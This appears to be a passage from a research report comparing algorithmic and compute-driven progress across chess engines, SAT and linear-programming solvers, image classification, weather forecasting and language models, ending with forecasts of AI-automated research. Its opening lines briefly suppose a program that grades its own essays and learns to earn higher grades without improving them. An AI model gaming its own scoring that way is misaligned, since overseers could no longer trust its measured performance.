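The loop depends on the third step. The rules of the game determine the winner, whatever the network predicted, so each result can correct a wrong estimate. A program that graded its own essays would have no such correction, and could learn to earn higher grades without writing better essays.

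In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) studied programs that learned four board games without training on human games. In Connect Four and Pentago, each tenfold increase in training compute added roughly the same number of Elo points, until the largest networks came close to perfect play.

Self-play guarantees plenty of data, but the mix of positions may not be useful for training. In Oware and checkers, networks above a certain size played worse than smaller ones. Many different games converge on the same few endings, so late positions appear unusually often in the training data. The larger networks got better at these positions and worse at the early ones, which matter more. The larger Oware networks had not reached perfect play, since networks trained with other settings reached higher ratings.

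### Language models and problems with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning gives language models something similar to self-play. The model attempts a mathematics problem or programming task many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeeded more likely. More compute produces more attempts without anyone having to write new text for the model to imitate.

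The comparison with Go has two limits. One set of rules can score every game of Go, but a language model needs many separate tasks, each with its own checker. These tasks are expensive, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are spending billions of dollars on data that includes them. The tasks also have to match the model's ability. A program that plays itself always has an opponent at its own level, but a language model learns nothing from a pass-or-fail problem that it never solves.

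Still, a large part of recent progress did not depend on predicting text better. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models with published parameters. Among models with the same pretraining loss, capability rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether he measured loss on code, web pages or a mixture.

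Going by Ivanov's estimate, progress might continue at about half its current speed if developers ran out of text and pretraining stopped improving. He is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. His estimate also covers everything after pretraining, including longer reasoning at run time, so it is an upper limit on what reinforcement learning contributed.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of faster progress on three of four capability measures and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models. These models improve most readily on tasks that a program can score, so the gains may be smaller in other work.

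### Can models write their own training text?

Generating synthetic text is a way to make data without a checker. Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model on their 200 million tokens, had it write new text, and trained a fresh model of the same size on a mix of the real and synthetic text. The second model did better than the first, and about as well as they predicted for an infinitely large model trained only on the real text.

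The teacher had learned only from the original tokens. Kim and colleagues favour the explanation that a student combines what the teacher learned with what it learns from its own different starting point, much as an ensemble does. When they used eight models as the teacher, a single student kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. In both experiments, extra compute got more out of the same text, but neither showed that generating text can teach a model facts missing from the original.

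Earlier studies had found that models trained on the output of other models can get worse, and Kim and colleagues avoided this by keeping the real text in the training mixture. It is not publicly known how well the technique works at the scale of leading models. Patel and Han call synthetic text a crucial question but did not test it.

They also point out that the alternative, stricter filtering, leaves less text. A large model then has to train on the same text dozens of times, and may do worse than it would on a bigger collection of lower average quality. The 12-fold gain they measured from better data in small models may therefore not fully carry over to large ones.

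OpenAI's record gives no sign that pretraining has stalled for lack of text. The supply of human text cannot have grown fast enough to explain the acceleration that Cotra and Denain measured, so the improvement must have come from something else, possibly including synthetic text. Pachocki does not say how much each source contributed.

### Do algorithms contribute more where data are scarce?

The scaling law predicts that algorithms should account for more of the progress when data run short, because compute alone stops helping. Baron and colleagues' results provide a small test. The loss fell by about 0.15 between the old recipe at 10¹⁹ FLOP and the new one at 10²⁰. Changing the recipe first lowers the loss by 0.08, or 53% of the total. Increasing compute first doesn't lower it at all, because the old recipe had already reached its lowest loss, so the new recipe accounts for the whole drop.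 The Shapley value for algorithms is the average of these two shares, about 77%.

This fits the prediction, but the comparison starts at the point where more compute no longer improved the old recipe's results. With a smaller starting budget, compute would account for a larger share of the progress.

Protein structure prediction fits too, since the jump in 2020 came mainly from a new design rather than more laboratory data. But a shortage of data makes new methods more valuable without making them easier to find. RNA structure prediction is an exception, because measured structures are even scarcer there and deep learning had still not beaten traditional methods by 2024.

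In image classification, the algorithmic share fell from 65–71% to 41–44% once networks trained on extra pictures, but scarce data doesn't seem to explain the high early share. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute between four and eleven times as much of the gain to methods that save compute as to methods that save data. In their equation, accuracy also improves faster over the years for networks short of compute than for networks short of pictures. If scarce data were the reason, we would expect the opposite of both results. The early share may have been high because methods that save compute improved fastest in the first years after AlexNet.

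Language models had plenty of text for most of 2012 to 2023, and their algorithmic share of 38% is the lowest of any field on the common scale. Recent estimates are higher, at 56–62%, which fits the prediction for a field that is running out of text. However, those estimates also count more kinds of improvement, so the rise may come from the change in method.

The prediction fails for games and classical problems. Algorithms account for 63% of Stockfish's progress, although the prediction implies a low share for programs that can make their own data. Crediting the gains from its neural network entirely to compute would lower that share to 44%, which is still above the figure for language models. Algorithms also account for roughly half of the progress in SAT solvers and optimization programs, which can't run short of data because they don't learn from any.

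## How do search and parallel hardware change what compute can buy?

The main obstacle for optimization solvers and traditional chess programs is the number of possibilities, which multiplies with every step they look ahead.

### The cost of looking ahead

If a player has b choices on each turn, the next d turns can go in b^d ways. In chess, b is about 35, so a program that looks four turns ahead has to examine about 1.5 million positions. A program that can examine C positions therefore reaches a depth of

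d = ln(C) / ln(b)

Ten times as much compute adds ln(10)/ln(35), or about 0.65 of a turn, however much the program had before.

Alpha-beta pruning, which nearly all traditional chess programs use, makes looking ahead much cheaper. Suppose the program has found a move that leads to a draw. It tries a second move and sees that one of the replies wins its queen. It can reject the second move at once, without examining the other 34 replies, because one good reply is enough to refute it. If the program always looks at the best moves first, it has to consider all 35 choices only on every other turn, and just one choice on the turns between. The cost falls from b^d to about b^(d/2):

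| Turns ahead | Full search | Alpha-beta, best case | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 35 | 35× |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 1,225 | 1,200× |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 43,000 | 43,000× |

The exact minimum for an even depth is 2b^(d/2) − 1 positions, so the true savings are about half as large. They are even smaller when the program examines moves in a poor order.

In the best case, each extra turn of lookahead multiplies the compute needed by the square root of 35, or 5.9, close to the sixfold increase Ken Thompson measured in his program Belle. A tenfold increase in compute then adds 1.3 turns. If each turn adds a similar number of rating points, Elo rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The line flattens once looking further ahead seldom changes the program's choice.

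Alpha-beta is an extreme example of a scale-dependent innovation. If it examines C positions, a full search needs about C² to look equally far ahead, so the compute-equivalent gain is C itself. (To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs about C^1.39.)

The split between algorithms and compute therefore depends heavily on which upgrade comes first. Suppose a computer can examine 1,225 positions, enough for a full search of two turns. A machine 35 times as fast extends the full search to three turns. Alpha-beta reaches four turns on the old machine and six on the new one. Of the four turns gained in total, alpha-beta accounts for two (50%) if it is added before the faster machine and three (75%) if it is added after.

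### Training in place of search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how compute affects the performance of programs that learn by self-play. He chose Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect opposite sides of the board. Hex can be played on a board of any size, so he could make the game harder by enlarging the board without changing the rules. He trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying the networks' size and the length of training.

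On every board, even the best networks played no better than chance when trained with very little compute. Above a threshold, each tenfold increase in training compute raised the best results by about 500 Elo points, until play was nearly perfect. Each step up in board size raised the threshold about fourfold and the compute needed for perfect play about sevenfold.

Neumann and Gros describe the same kind of relationship with a power law. They define a player's strength γ so that player A beats player B with probability γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B), which makes Elo equal to 400 × log₁₀(γ) plus a constant. If γ grows as C^α, where C is compute, each tenfold increase in compute adds 400α points. Jones's 500 points imply an α of 1.25. Jones notes that his results resemble a game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice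 the compute would win two thirds of the time. The resemblance is approximate, because α is 1 in that game and a tenfold increase would add 400 points rather than 500.

Jones also varied how many positions his 9×9 networks searched before each move, from 1 to 512. Each tenfold increase in training compute let him cut run-time compute by a factor of about 15 without weakening play, until the program was searching only one position. He had expected that improving play would take less compute at run time than in training, because a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to prepare the network for all of them.

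A swap experiment with chess programs counts only run-time compute. If Jones's networks had been chess programs in such an experiment, ten times as much training would have looked like a 15-fold improvement in software, even though he never changed the algorithm.

Training also seems to help most where search takes a lot of compute. In Connect Four, Neumann and Gros found that networks evaluated the most common positions most accurately. Those are mostly early positions with many possible continuations, and an alpha-beta solver takes exponentially longer to solve them than the rarer late ones.

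### Work that can run in parallel

A GPU has thousands of small arithmetic units, so it is fast only if a program can keep many of them busy at once. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in a neural network, does this well. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns gives a million results, each the sum of 1,000 products. The results don't depend on each other, so the units can calculate many of them at once. The GPU also uses each input number 1,000 times, so it spends relatively little time fetching data.

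SAT solvers are much harder to run in parallel. With clause learning, every contradiction adds a condition that changes where the solver searches next, so each stage depends on the ones before. Several processors can divide up the search, but some parts turn out to be trivial and others enormous. They can also race to solve the same problem and share the conditions they learn, but then they repeat some of each other's work.

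The simplex method for linear programming is also hard to run in parallel. It may take millions of steps from one corner of the feasible region to the next, and Rothberg (2026) explains in *Empirical Asymptotic Runtime Analysis of Linear Programming Algorithms* that each step depends on the result of the one before. The calculation within a single step is too sparse to spread easily over many processors.

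Amdahl's law gives the limit on what faster hardware can do for a program that runs partly step by step:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

*SatIn* (Zhu, Rucker and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier custom chips for SAT did not speed up about 10% of the running time. Even if such a chip did the other 90% a thousand times faster, the whole program would run only 9.9 times as fast, and speeding up that 90% further could never make the program more than 10 times as fast.

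Zhu and colleagues designed, but did not build, a chip that handles more than 99% of the work of SAT solving, including clause learning. In simulations it was on average 72 times as fast as Glucose, the winner of the 2016 SAT competition. The result suggests that SAT is a worse fit for today's common processors than for hardware in general.

Amdahl's law also means that two ways of measuring growth in compute can give different values. Suppose algorithms make a program 100 times as efficient, and a new computer has 1,000 times the arithmetic power of the old one but runs the original program only 10 times as fast. On a log scale, algorithms account for 40% of the total gain if an analyst counts arithmetic power, and 67% if the analyst times the original program on both computers.

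### Transformers and LSTMs

To process the thousandth word of a passage, an LSTM needs the internal state it had after the 999th, so a GPU has to work through 1,000 steps one after another. The GPU can process many passages at once, but larger batches eventually stop helping.

During training, a transformer can process every position in a passage at once because the whole passage is already known. Only its layers have to run in order. It loses this advantage when it generates text, because each new word depends on the previous ones.

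Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 7.9× to 29× from switching to transformers in their experiments. That range doesn't include the benefit of keeping parallel chips busy, because they counted operations regardless of how much of the chip was in use. The benefit probably shows up under compute instead. Developers raised training compute about fourfold a year largely by using more chips at once, which would have been much harder with a network that processes one word at a time. Studies that count FLOP are therefore likely to attribute to compute some of the progress that the transformer made possible.

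### Linear programming on graphics processors

Researchers have recently found a GPU-friendly way to solve linear programs. A first-order method called PDHG starts with a rough solution and improves it in small steps. Each step consists mainly of multiplying the problem's matrix by a list of numbers, which a GPU can spread over its many units. The steps have to happen in order, and there may be a huge number of them, but each one takes little computation.

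When Rothberg, who works for the solver company Gurobi, compared a small 8-core server with a newer machine that had a 64-core processor and a GPU, the speedup depended on the algorithm. PDHG ran about 40 times as fast on the new machine's GPU. The interior-point method, the usual choice for large problems, ran about 8 times as fast on its 64-core processor.

In October 2026, Lu and Tang (2026), in *H-PDLP*, tested their GPU solver against Gurobi and other programs. The GPU was an Nvidia H100, and the other solvers had 16 processor cores. The first set of problems consists of mixed-integer programs without the whole-number requirement, and the second is a set of hard linear programs that the researcher Hans Mittelmann maintains. The times are geometric means, and unsolved problems count as the full time limit:

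| Solver | Hardware | 383 easier problems: solved, mean time | 49 harder problems: solved, mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi, dual simplex | Processor | 369, 13.0 s | 42, 485 s |
| Gurobi, interior-point | Processor | 368, 8.8 s | 45, 50 s |
| Google's PDLP, first-order | Processor | 373, 24.2 s | 43, 276 s |
| H-PDLP, strict accuracy | GPU | 382, 4.0 s | 47, 22 s |
| H-PDLP, loose accuracy | GPU | 383, 1.1 s | 49, 6.7 s |

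At strict accuracy, the GPU solver was a little over twice as fast as Gurobi's interior-point method. On an ordinary processor, a first-order solver was slower than Gurobi, even though it stopped at a looser accuracy. Most of the advantage therefore required both the new method and the new hardware, and how much is credited to algorithms or to compute again depends on which is upgraded first.

The averages include very large wins and losses on individual problems. *On the Relationships Among GPU-Accelerated First-Order Methods for Solving Linear Programming* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists the times for each of Mittelmann's 49 problems. The paper's GPU solver, HPR-LP, was 1.4 times as fast as Gurobi's interior-point method on average. It was faster on 27 problems and slower on 20, and neither solved the other two.

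| Problem | HPR-LP on a GPU | Gurobi |
|---|---|---|
| neos3 | 0.4 s | 321 s |
| L1_sixm250obs | 2.5 s | 229 s |
| cont1 | 56 s | 1.0 s |
| bdry2 | 3,950 s | 10.7 s |
| ns168703 | Unsolved after 15,000 s | 4.4 s |

Both studies also switched off the solvers' own presolve, which simplifies a problem before the main calculation. Lu and Tang replaced it with the same outside presolve program for all the solvers in the table above. Switching off the built-in presolve may have slowed the commercial solvers. In an earlier test by Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *cuPDLP-C*, the commercial solver COPT averaged 13.8 seconds on 49 of Mittelmann's problems using a desktop processor, faster than H-PDLP's 22 seconds at strict accuracy. The early GPU solver in that test was two to four times slower than COPT, even with looser accuracy. But on one problem with 29 million variables, it took 15 minutes,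 compared with COPT's 16.5 hours.

Rothberg's results are less favourable to GPUs. He compared PDHG on the GPU with the interior-point method on large problems from six industries. PDHG was clearly faster in two, slower in one and about as fast in three, but its errors were 10,000 to 100,000 times as large. Making PDHG's answers precise requires a further step called crossover, which runs in sequence much like the simplex method. With crossover included, the interior-point method was faster in two industries and slower in one. Two were close, and neither method produced a precise answer for the sixth, gas networks. Rothberg's company has an interest in the result, although it also sells a GPU version of PDHG.

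### Stockfish and Leela

Chess programs that run on different kinds of hardware have competed for years. Stockfish, which runs on CPUs, and Leela Chess Zero, which runs a large neural network on GPUs, have often met in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC).

Leela won the championship's 17th season, then lost the next final to Stockfish by 53.5 to 46.5 (*The TCEC18 Computer Chess Superfinal*). It also lost all six finals from Season 23 to Season 28, scoring between 41.5 and 48 points out of 100 (Blass, 2026, *TCEC S29 Superfinal*). Leela was not in the 2026 final, in which Stockfish beat a program called Reckless (Chessdom, *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*).

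In *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, Rebel (2026) asked whether it was fair to give Stockfish 512 processor threads and Leela eight GPUs. Most replies said that the hardware, if anything, favoured Leela. The chess programmer Jonathan Rosenthal pointed out that Leela's GPUs can draw 4,600 watts, compared with 720 for Stockfish's processors. Another programmer, Andrew Grant, mentioned another competition that has kept the same hardware for years. Leela used to compete for first place but has dropped to fifth in the slower games there, so the change must have come from software.

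Running well on GPUs was therefore not enough to keep Leela ahead. But Stockfish also benefits from GPUs indirectly, because its small network learned partly from Leela.

### The hardware lottery

Hardware can also influence which algorithms people develop. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

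Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors moved data in and out of memory too slowly for large matrix multiplications. Companies had developed GPUs for graphics and video games, and in the 2000s researchers began to train networks on them. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, other researchers did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

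Hooker worries that specialised chips now make it more expensive to try anything unusual. Capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and Google's TPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about transformers, which could crowd out models that write text by diffusion, gradually refining a whole passage.

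*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can also shape hardware by writing software for planned chips before they are widely available, which creates a market for them. Google designed its TPUs for neural networks after those had proved useful, and Hooker agrees that hardware is in many ways catching up with machine learning. A new chip cost $30–80 million and took two to three years to develop, so manufacturers had good reason to build for methods that were already popular.

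That reply explains why successful methods get better hardware, but it does little to help methods that have not yet had a chance to succeed. It also makes the lottery hard to test. To know whether the transformer won on merit, we would need to know how well its rivals would do on chips designed for them, after similar research effort. A field can still adapt to hardware designed for something else. In linear programming, optimization researchers turned PDHG, a method from image processing, into a competitive solver on such chips.

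### Do search and hardware fit predict the shares?

If search explained the differences between fields, those that rely on it should have high algorithmic shares, because extra compute adds so little search depth that any method that looks a turn or two further ahead is worth a large multiple of compute. If hardware fit explained them, fields that suit parallel chips should have low algorithmic shares, because their developers can make progress by adding chips.

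| Field | Large search? | Main hardware in the period studied | Log share of algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Yes | Ordinary processors | 63% |
| Mixed-integer programming | Yes | Ordinary processors | 51–57% |
| Linear programming | No | Ordinary processors | 42–61% |
| Image classification | No | GPUs and TPUs | 45% |
| Language models | No | GPUs and TPUs | 38% |

Reliance on search weakly predicts a field's share. The two fields that rely on search have fairly high shares, but linear programming, which doesn't, has shares across much of the same range. Simulations of many objects attracting one another have a share of 59% and don't need a large search either.

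Hardware fit explains the differences slightly better, since the two fields that use GPUs have some of the lowest algorithmic shares. It also helps explain why compute grew so much faster in those fields, and that faster growth was enough to account for the gap between language models and Stockfish. But the same simulations are evidence against it, because they can usually run on many processors at once and still have a high algorithmic share. Running well in parallel also doesn't guarantee that extra compute will help. The protein program Rosetta ran easily on many volunteers' computers at once, yet extra compute barely improved its predictions for hard proteins.

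Go could help decide between the two explanations, because its best programs rely on search and also run on GPUs. A high share would favour search, and a low one would favour hardware fit. The published regression for Go reports only the variance explained, not the share, so nobody can yet add Go to the table.

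## Which past domain is the best guide for forecasting frontier models?

Reference-class forecasting means predicting a new case from a set of similar past cases. For example, someone planning a railway might look up how late earlier railways opened instead of estimating the time for each step of the new one. For frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time), it is hard to decide which past cases are similar enough.

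Grace collected her six histories for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to help predict how AI would improve once it could work on its own algorithms. She found that gains from algorithms were 50–100% as large as gains from hardware, so algorithms accounted for 33–50% of the combined gains. She suggested that if algorithms reliably became twice as good every six months to five years, a period of rapid self-improvement by AI might take about that long.

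*How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* uses chess because the game has a long history and a consistent measure of performance, though Christiano did not think it the most relevant field. Before running further tests, hippke predicted in the comments that software would account for about 70% of progress over 25 years, give or take 10 percentage points. His later tests of Stockfish, which cover only eight years, imply a share of 67–77%.

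Forecasts of AI have often relied on image classification. Tom Davidson used it in his 2023 takeoff model, which simulates how fast AI would progress as it automates more work. That model covers hardware research and rising spending as well as software, according to Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, also starts from image classification. It combines a 3-fold yearly gain from algorithms with 1.5-fold from cheaper computing and 2.5-fold from bigger budgets, so effective compute grows about 11-fold a year. The report rounds this down to 10-fold, or 10 billion-fold in a decade.

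The two cited image-classification studies found slower algorithmic progress, about 1.7-fold and 2.5-fold a year. At the lower rate, effective compute would grow 6.3-fold a year and 100 million-fold in a decade, a hundredth of the forecast.

### How similar are the past domains?

Five features affect how well a past domain can predict progress in frontier models:

| Field | Yearly growth in compute | Training data | Do gains from algorithms grow with scale? | Yearly growth in research effort | Breadth |
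|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier language models | 4.1× | Human text, plus generated text and practice tasks | Yes, for the transformer | 2–3× (staff) | Very broad |
| Image classification | 3.1× | Mostly a fixed set of photographs | Possibly | 1.9× (authors) | One task |
| Stockfish | 1.3× | Positions that chess programs have scored | Partly | 1.2× (tests) | One game |
| SAT solving and linear programming | 1.2× on an ordinary machine | None | Often, with the size of the problem | 1.1× (authors) | Many problems of the same form |
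| Protein structure prediction | About 4×, from five systems | Laboratory measurements | Unknown | Unknown | One scientific task |
| Weather forecasting | 1.5× | Not used by conventional models for training | Unknown | Slightly negative (staff) | One scientific task |

The growth rates for authors are calculated from figures in *Estimating Idea Production*, which counted how many people published research on each subject. The weather figures are for the US agency NOAA, whose staff fell from nearly 13,000 in 1997 to 11,000 in 2015, according to Thompson and colleagues.

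Among the older fields, image classification is the closest match to frontier models. It also uses neural networks, and both its compute and its research community grew quickly. The chess engine Stockfish is much better documented, but its compute and research effort grew far more slowly.

Frontier models are broader than any of the older fields, so a method for them has to help with many kinds of work, whereas a chess programmer can use a trick that works only in chess. Progress may also be faster on tasks that are easy to measure, which is partly why the researcher Ajeya Cotra lowered her estimate of software progress in her forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. Lowering it may have been a mistake, and Epoch AI reports an argument that her original median date, around 2050, was more than a decade too late because she had underestimated software progress.

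### How much progress does extra research buy?

Forecasters can also use these histories to estimate r, the returns to research effort. Doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency if r is 1 and quadruples it if r is 2.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains why the value of r would matter if AI took over research. It starts from the equation that Erdil used in his parity model, where A is efficiency and E is research effort:

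growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Doubling efficiency (A) then doubles the amount of research (E), so E is proportional to A and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Each improvement makes the next one come faster if r = λ/β is above 1, and progress slows down if r is below 1.

*Estimating Idea Production* gives these values:

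| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Returns to research, r (90% interval) | Simple ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 19 months | 0.83 (about 0.6 to 1.1) | 2.4 |
| Image classification | 9 months | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) | 1.66 |
| SAT solving | 2 years | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) | 1.51 |

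For comparison, estimates for productivity in the US economy are about 0.25 to 0.32. Most of the software estimates are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solving excludes values below 1.

Epoch AI trusts the Stockfish estimate most because it uses 255 measurements of efficiency and daily counts of tests. The other four estimates each rest on a single growth rate. The last column divides the growth in efficiency by the growth in effort. For Stockfish, this gives almost three times the full analysis's value of 0.83, because neither quantity grew steadily. The estimate of about 1 for language models comes from the same division, so it could be well off too. This method makes Stockfish's returns look more than twice those of language models, but that lead disappears if Stockfish's value is 0.83.

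The SAT estimate has the weakest basis because the researchers inferred its two-year doubling time rather than deriving it from measured speeds. They combined Moore's law with the statement by Fichte and colleagues that algorithms had at least as much impact as hardware. The image classification result is sensitive to the choice of study. Using Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling time instead of 9 months would lower the simple ratio from 1.45 to 0.82, if research effort grew at the same rate.

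Strictly speaking, the threshold of 1 also applies only to the efficiency of running AI systems, because that efficiency determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of computers can support. The image-classification data instead measure training efficiency, and the reinforcement-learning data measure how much practice a program needs.

Epoch AI's newer estimate that language models progress 10-fold a year, instead of 3-fold, would raise their r from about 1 to 2.1 if nothing else changed. But these models of research leave out a possible shortage of compute for experiments. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) considers a case where compute makes up about two thirds of research input and labour one third. Efficiency grows about 3-fold a year, research compute 3.7-fold and staff 2.3-fold. This puts r close to 1, but adding researchers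 without adding compute brings only a third of that return, about 0.3. Whether AI researchers could keep speeding up progress on a fixed stock of computers therefore depends at least as much on how heavily research relies on compute for experiments as on which past field is used to estimate r.

### What happens if growth in compute slows down?

Suppose compute has been growing 4-fold a year and algorithms have been improving 3-fold a year, so effective compute has been growing 12-fold a year. If growth in compute slows to 2-fold a year, growth in effective compute will depend on whether algorithmic progress slows too.

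If algorithms still improve 3-fold a year, effective compute grows 2 × 3 = 6-fold a year. At the other extreme, if the gain from algorithms depends wholly on compute, it is proportional to C^0.79, where C is compute, because 4^0.79 is about 3. Doubling compute would then bring a 2^0.79, or 1.7-fold, gain from algorithms, and effective compute would grow about 3.5-fold a year.

| Gain from algorithms | Growth in effective compute if compute doubles each year | Growth if compute stays constant | Time to repeat five years of past progress if compute doubles each year |
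|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of compute | 6× a year | 3× a year | 6.9 years |
| Half dependent on compute, on a log scale | 4.6× a year | 1.7× a year | 8.2 years |
| Wholly dependent on compute | 3.5× a year | None | 10 years |

After five years, effective compute would have grown about 7,800-fold in the first case and 500-fold in the last. The algorithmic share would be 61% in the first case and 44% in the last. The share was also 44% before the slowdown, so it can stay the same even when progress slows sharply.

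Different past domains support different rows of the table. Chess supports the first row, because programs became about 600 Elo points stronger after Deep Blue without examining more positions. Linear programming partly supports the last row, because its algorithms improved little between 2004 and 2011, when processor cores were also gaining speed more slowly.

For language models, Gundlach and colleagues suggest that steady growth in compute may explain most of the measured algorithmic progress since 2017. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute as C^0.39, about half the exponent in the last row. If other improvements continued at their own pace, the middle row would be a reasonable guess. Genewein and colleagues instead attribute efficiency gains mainly to many small changes, which fits the first row better. But Gundlach and colleagues found that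 most of the small changes they tested contributed little.

Epoch AI reported in February 2026 that models had kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute. But the world's total stock of AI chips was still growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, so developers could still run more experiments and generate more data. The past year's progress therefore does not show what would happen if all compute grew more slowly.

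### A warning from weather forecasting

Conventional weather models divide the atmosphere into cells and use physics to calculate how conditions in each cell change. Smaller cells make forecasts more accurate, but halving their size in all three dimensions requires about eight times as many calculations. Europe's main forecasting centre narrowed its cells from 210 km in 1979 to 9 km in 2016. Forecasters also run the same model many times with slightly different starting conditions, which can multiply the compute by 50 to 100.

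Thompson and colleagues compared the size of NOAA's computers with the errors in its temperature forecasts:

| Days ahead | Fall in error per tenfold increase in compute | Variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33°F | 94% |
| 4 | 0.35°F | 90% |
| 5 | 0.33°F | 92% |
| 6 | 0.36°F | 76% |
| 7 | 0.30°F | 73% |

The average error of three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. NOAA's computing power grew by 48% a year, and at the fitted rate that growth would account for about 2.5 of the 2.8 degrees of improvement. As in the chess regression, compute and methods improved together, so their effects are hard to separate.

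Anyone who used the regression results in 2022 to forecast progress in weather prediction would have expected further gains to require much more compute. Meteorologists wanted models with 1 km cells and more detail, which would take about 2,000 times as much compute. According to the regression, that would reduce the error by only about 1.1°F.

Neural networks trained on past weather have overtaken conventional forecasting models on many measures. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, was more accurate than the leading European model on about 90% of 1,380 measures. Training took about four weeks on 32 of Google's AI chips. GraphCast could then produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip, while the conventional method can take hours on a supercomputer. In 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own learned model alongside its conventional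 one, and reported that the learned model used about a thousandth as much energy per forecast.

The new models still relied on earlier compute. GraphCast learned from decades of weather records that the European centre had reconstructed by combining old measurements with a conventional forecasting model. As with Stockfish's neural network, the compute needed to run the finished program does not include the earlier compute it benefits from.

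Even a very high R² is therefore little evidence that a trend will hold after a change of method. The regression could estimate how much physical simulations gained from bigger computers, but it had no data on learned ones. Frontier models already use learning instead of hand-written rules, so they can't repeat this particular gain. A different change of method could still break their current relationship between compute and performance.

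### Recent language models or a mix of fields?

Recent language models are the most obvious reference class because they share a basic design, developers and much of their data with the models people want to forecast. Using them also avoids averaging across older fields, which progressed at very different speeds. Better algorithms raised efficiency 1.1-fold a year in linear programming and 2.5-fold a year in image classification, so an average would depend mostly on which fields the forecaster included.

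*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates for language models with fairly similar halving times of about 8, 6 and 7½ months. The first comes from past training runs, the second is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third comes from the falling price of using open models. Because they measure different kinds of efficiency, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

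Epoch AI's 80% interval for algorithmic progress is 2-fold to 50-fold a year. If compute keeps growing 4-fold a year, effective compute would grow between 8-fold and 200-fold a year. The recent record is also short, and its trend can change quickly, as it did in early 2026, when pretraining loss began falling about seven times as fast.

Christiano argues for learning from many fields. He thinks that if doubling research effort has roughly doubled performance in several fields, the same is more likely to happen with neural networks, even if the methods differ. He expects AI that helps with research to resemble chess, SAT solving, image classification and factoring more than a problem like multiplication, where people found good methods long ago.

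A reader of his post objected that past problems range from those where nearly all progress came from software to those where nearly all came from hardware. Knowing where chess falls in that range is useful only if there is a reason to expect AI to be near chess. The objection is strongest when a forecaster uses chess alone. A forecaster who uses several fields can at least see how much the results vary, although progress on well-known problems may have been unusually fast.

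Recent language models are the better guide to the current rate of progress, because older fields differ too much from frontier models in compute and research effort. A broader mix of fields is better for judging how that rate might change, because it includes possibilities that a forecast based only on recent language models would leave out. Chess shows that software can keep improving when hardware spending falls, and weather forecasting and protein structure prediction show that a new method can end a long period of slow progress.

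### What changes when AI does the research?

All these histories come from periods when people did nearly all the research. Grace warned in 2013 that past rates would not be strong evidence about progress after human-level AI, because AI researchers could be more productive and attract far more investment.

That change has begun. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Anthropic's 2025 models. Epoch AI found that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and 8% a year later.

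More AI researchers may not produce proportionally more progress. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, summarised by Epoch AI, that progress may be limited by how well millions of AI researchers can divide up their work, coordinate and combine the results. Human research communities never grew as quickly as the number of AI researchers could, so past estimates of r may not apply. Ho and Whitfill likewise warn against using the equation far outside the conditions that produced its data.

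Yet models of automated research still use those estimates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* examines how much each improvement in AI must speed up research for progress to keep accelerating without more people or compute. It measures AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Gaining one point on the index takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency, so if r is 1, research productivity must rise by at least 15% per point.

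The actual rise seems to have been smaller. Anthropic's researchers reported that AI made them about four times as productive by early 2026, after a gain of roughly 16 points since early 2025. That is about 9% per point, and the self-reported figure is probably too high. But the effect has been growing, so the paper does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold also changes with the past domain used to estimate r:

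| Source of r | Returns to research, r | Rise in research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.83 | 19% |
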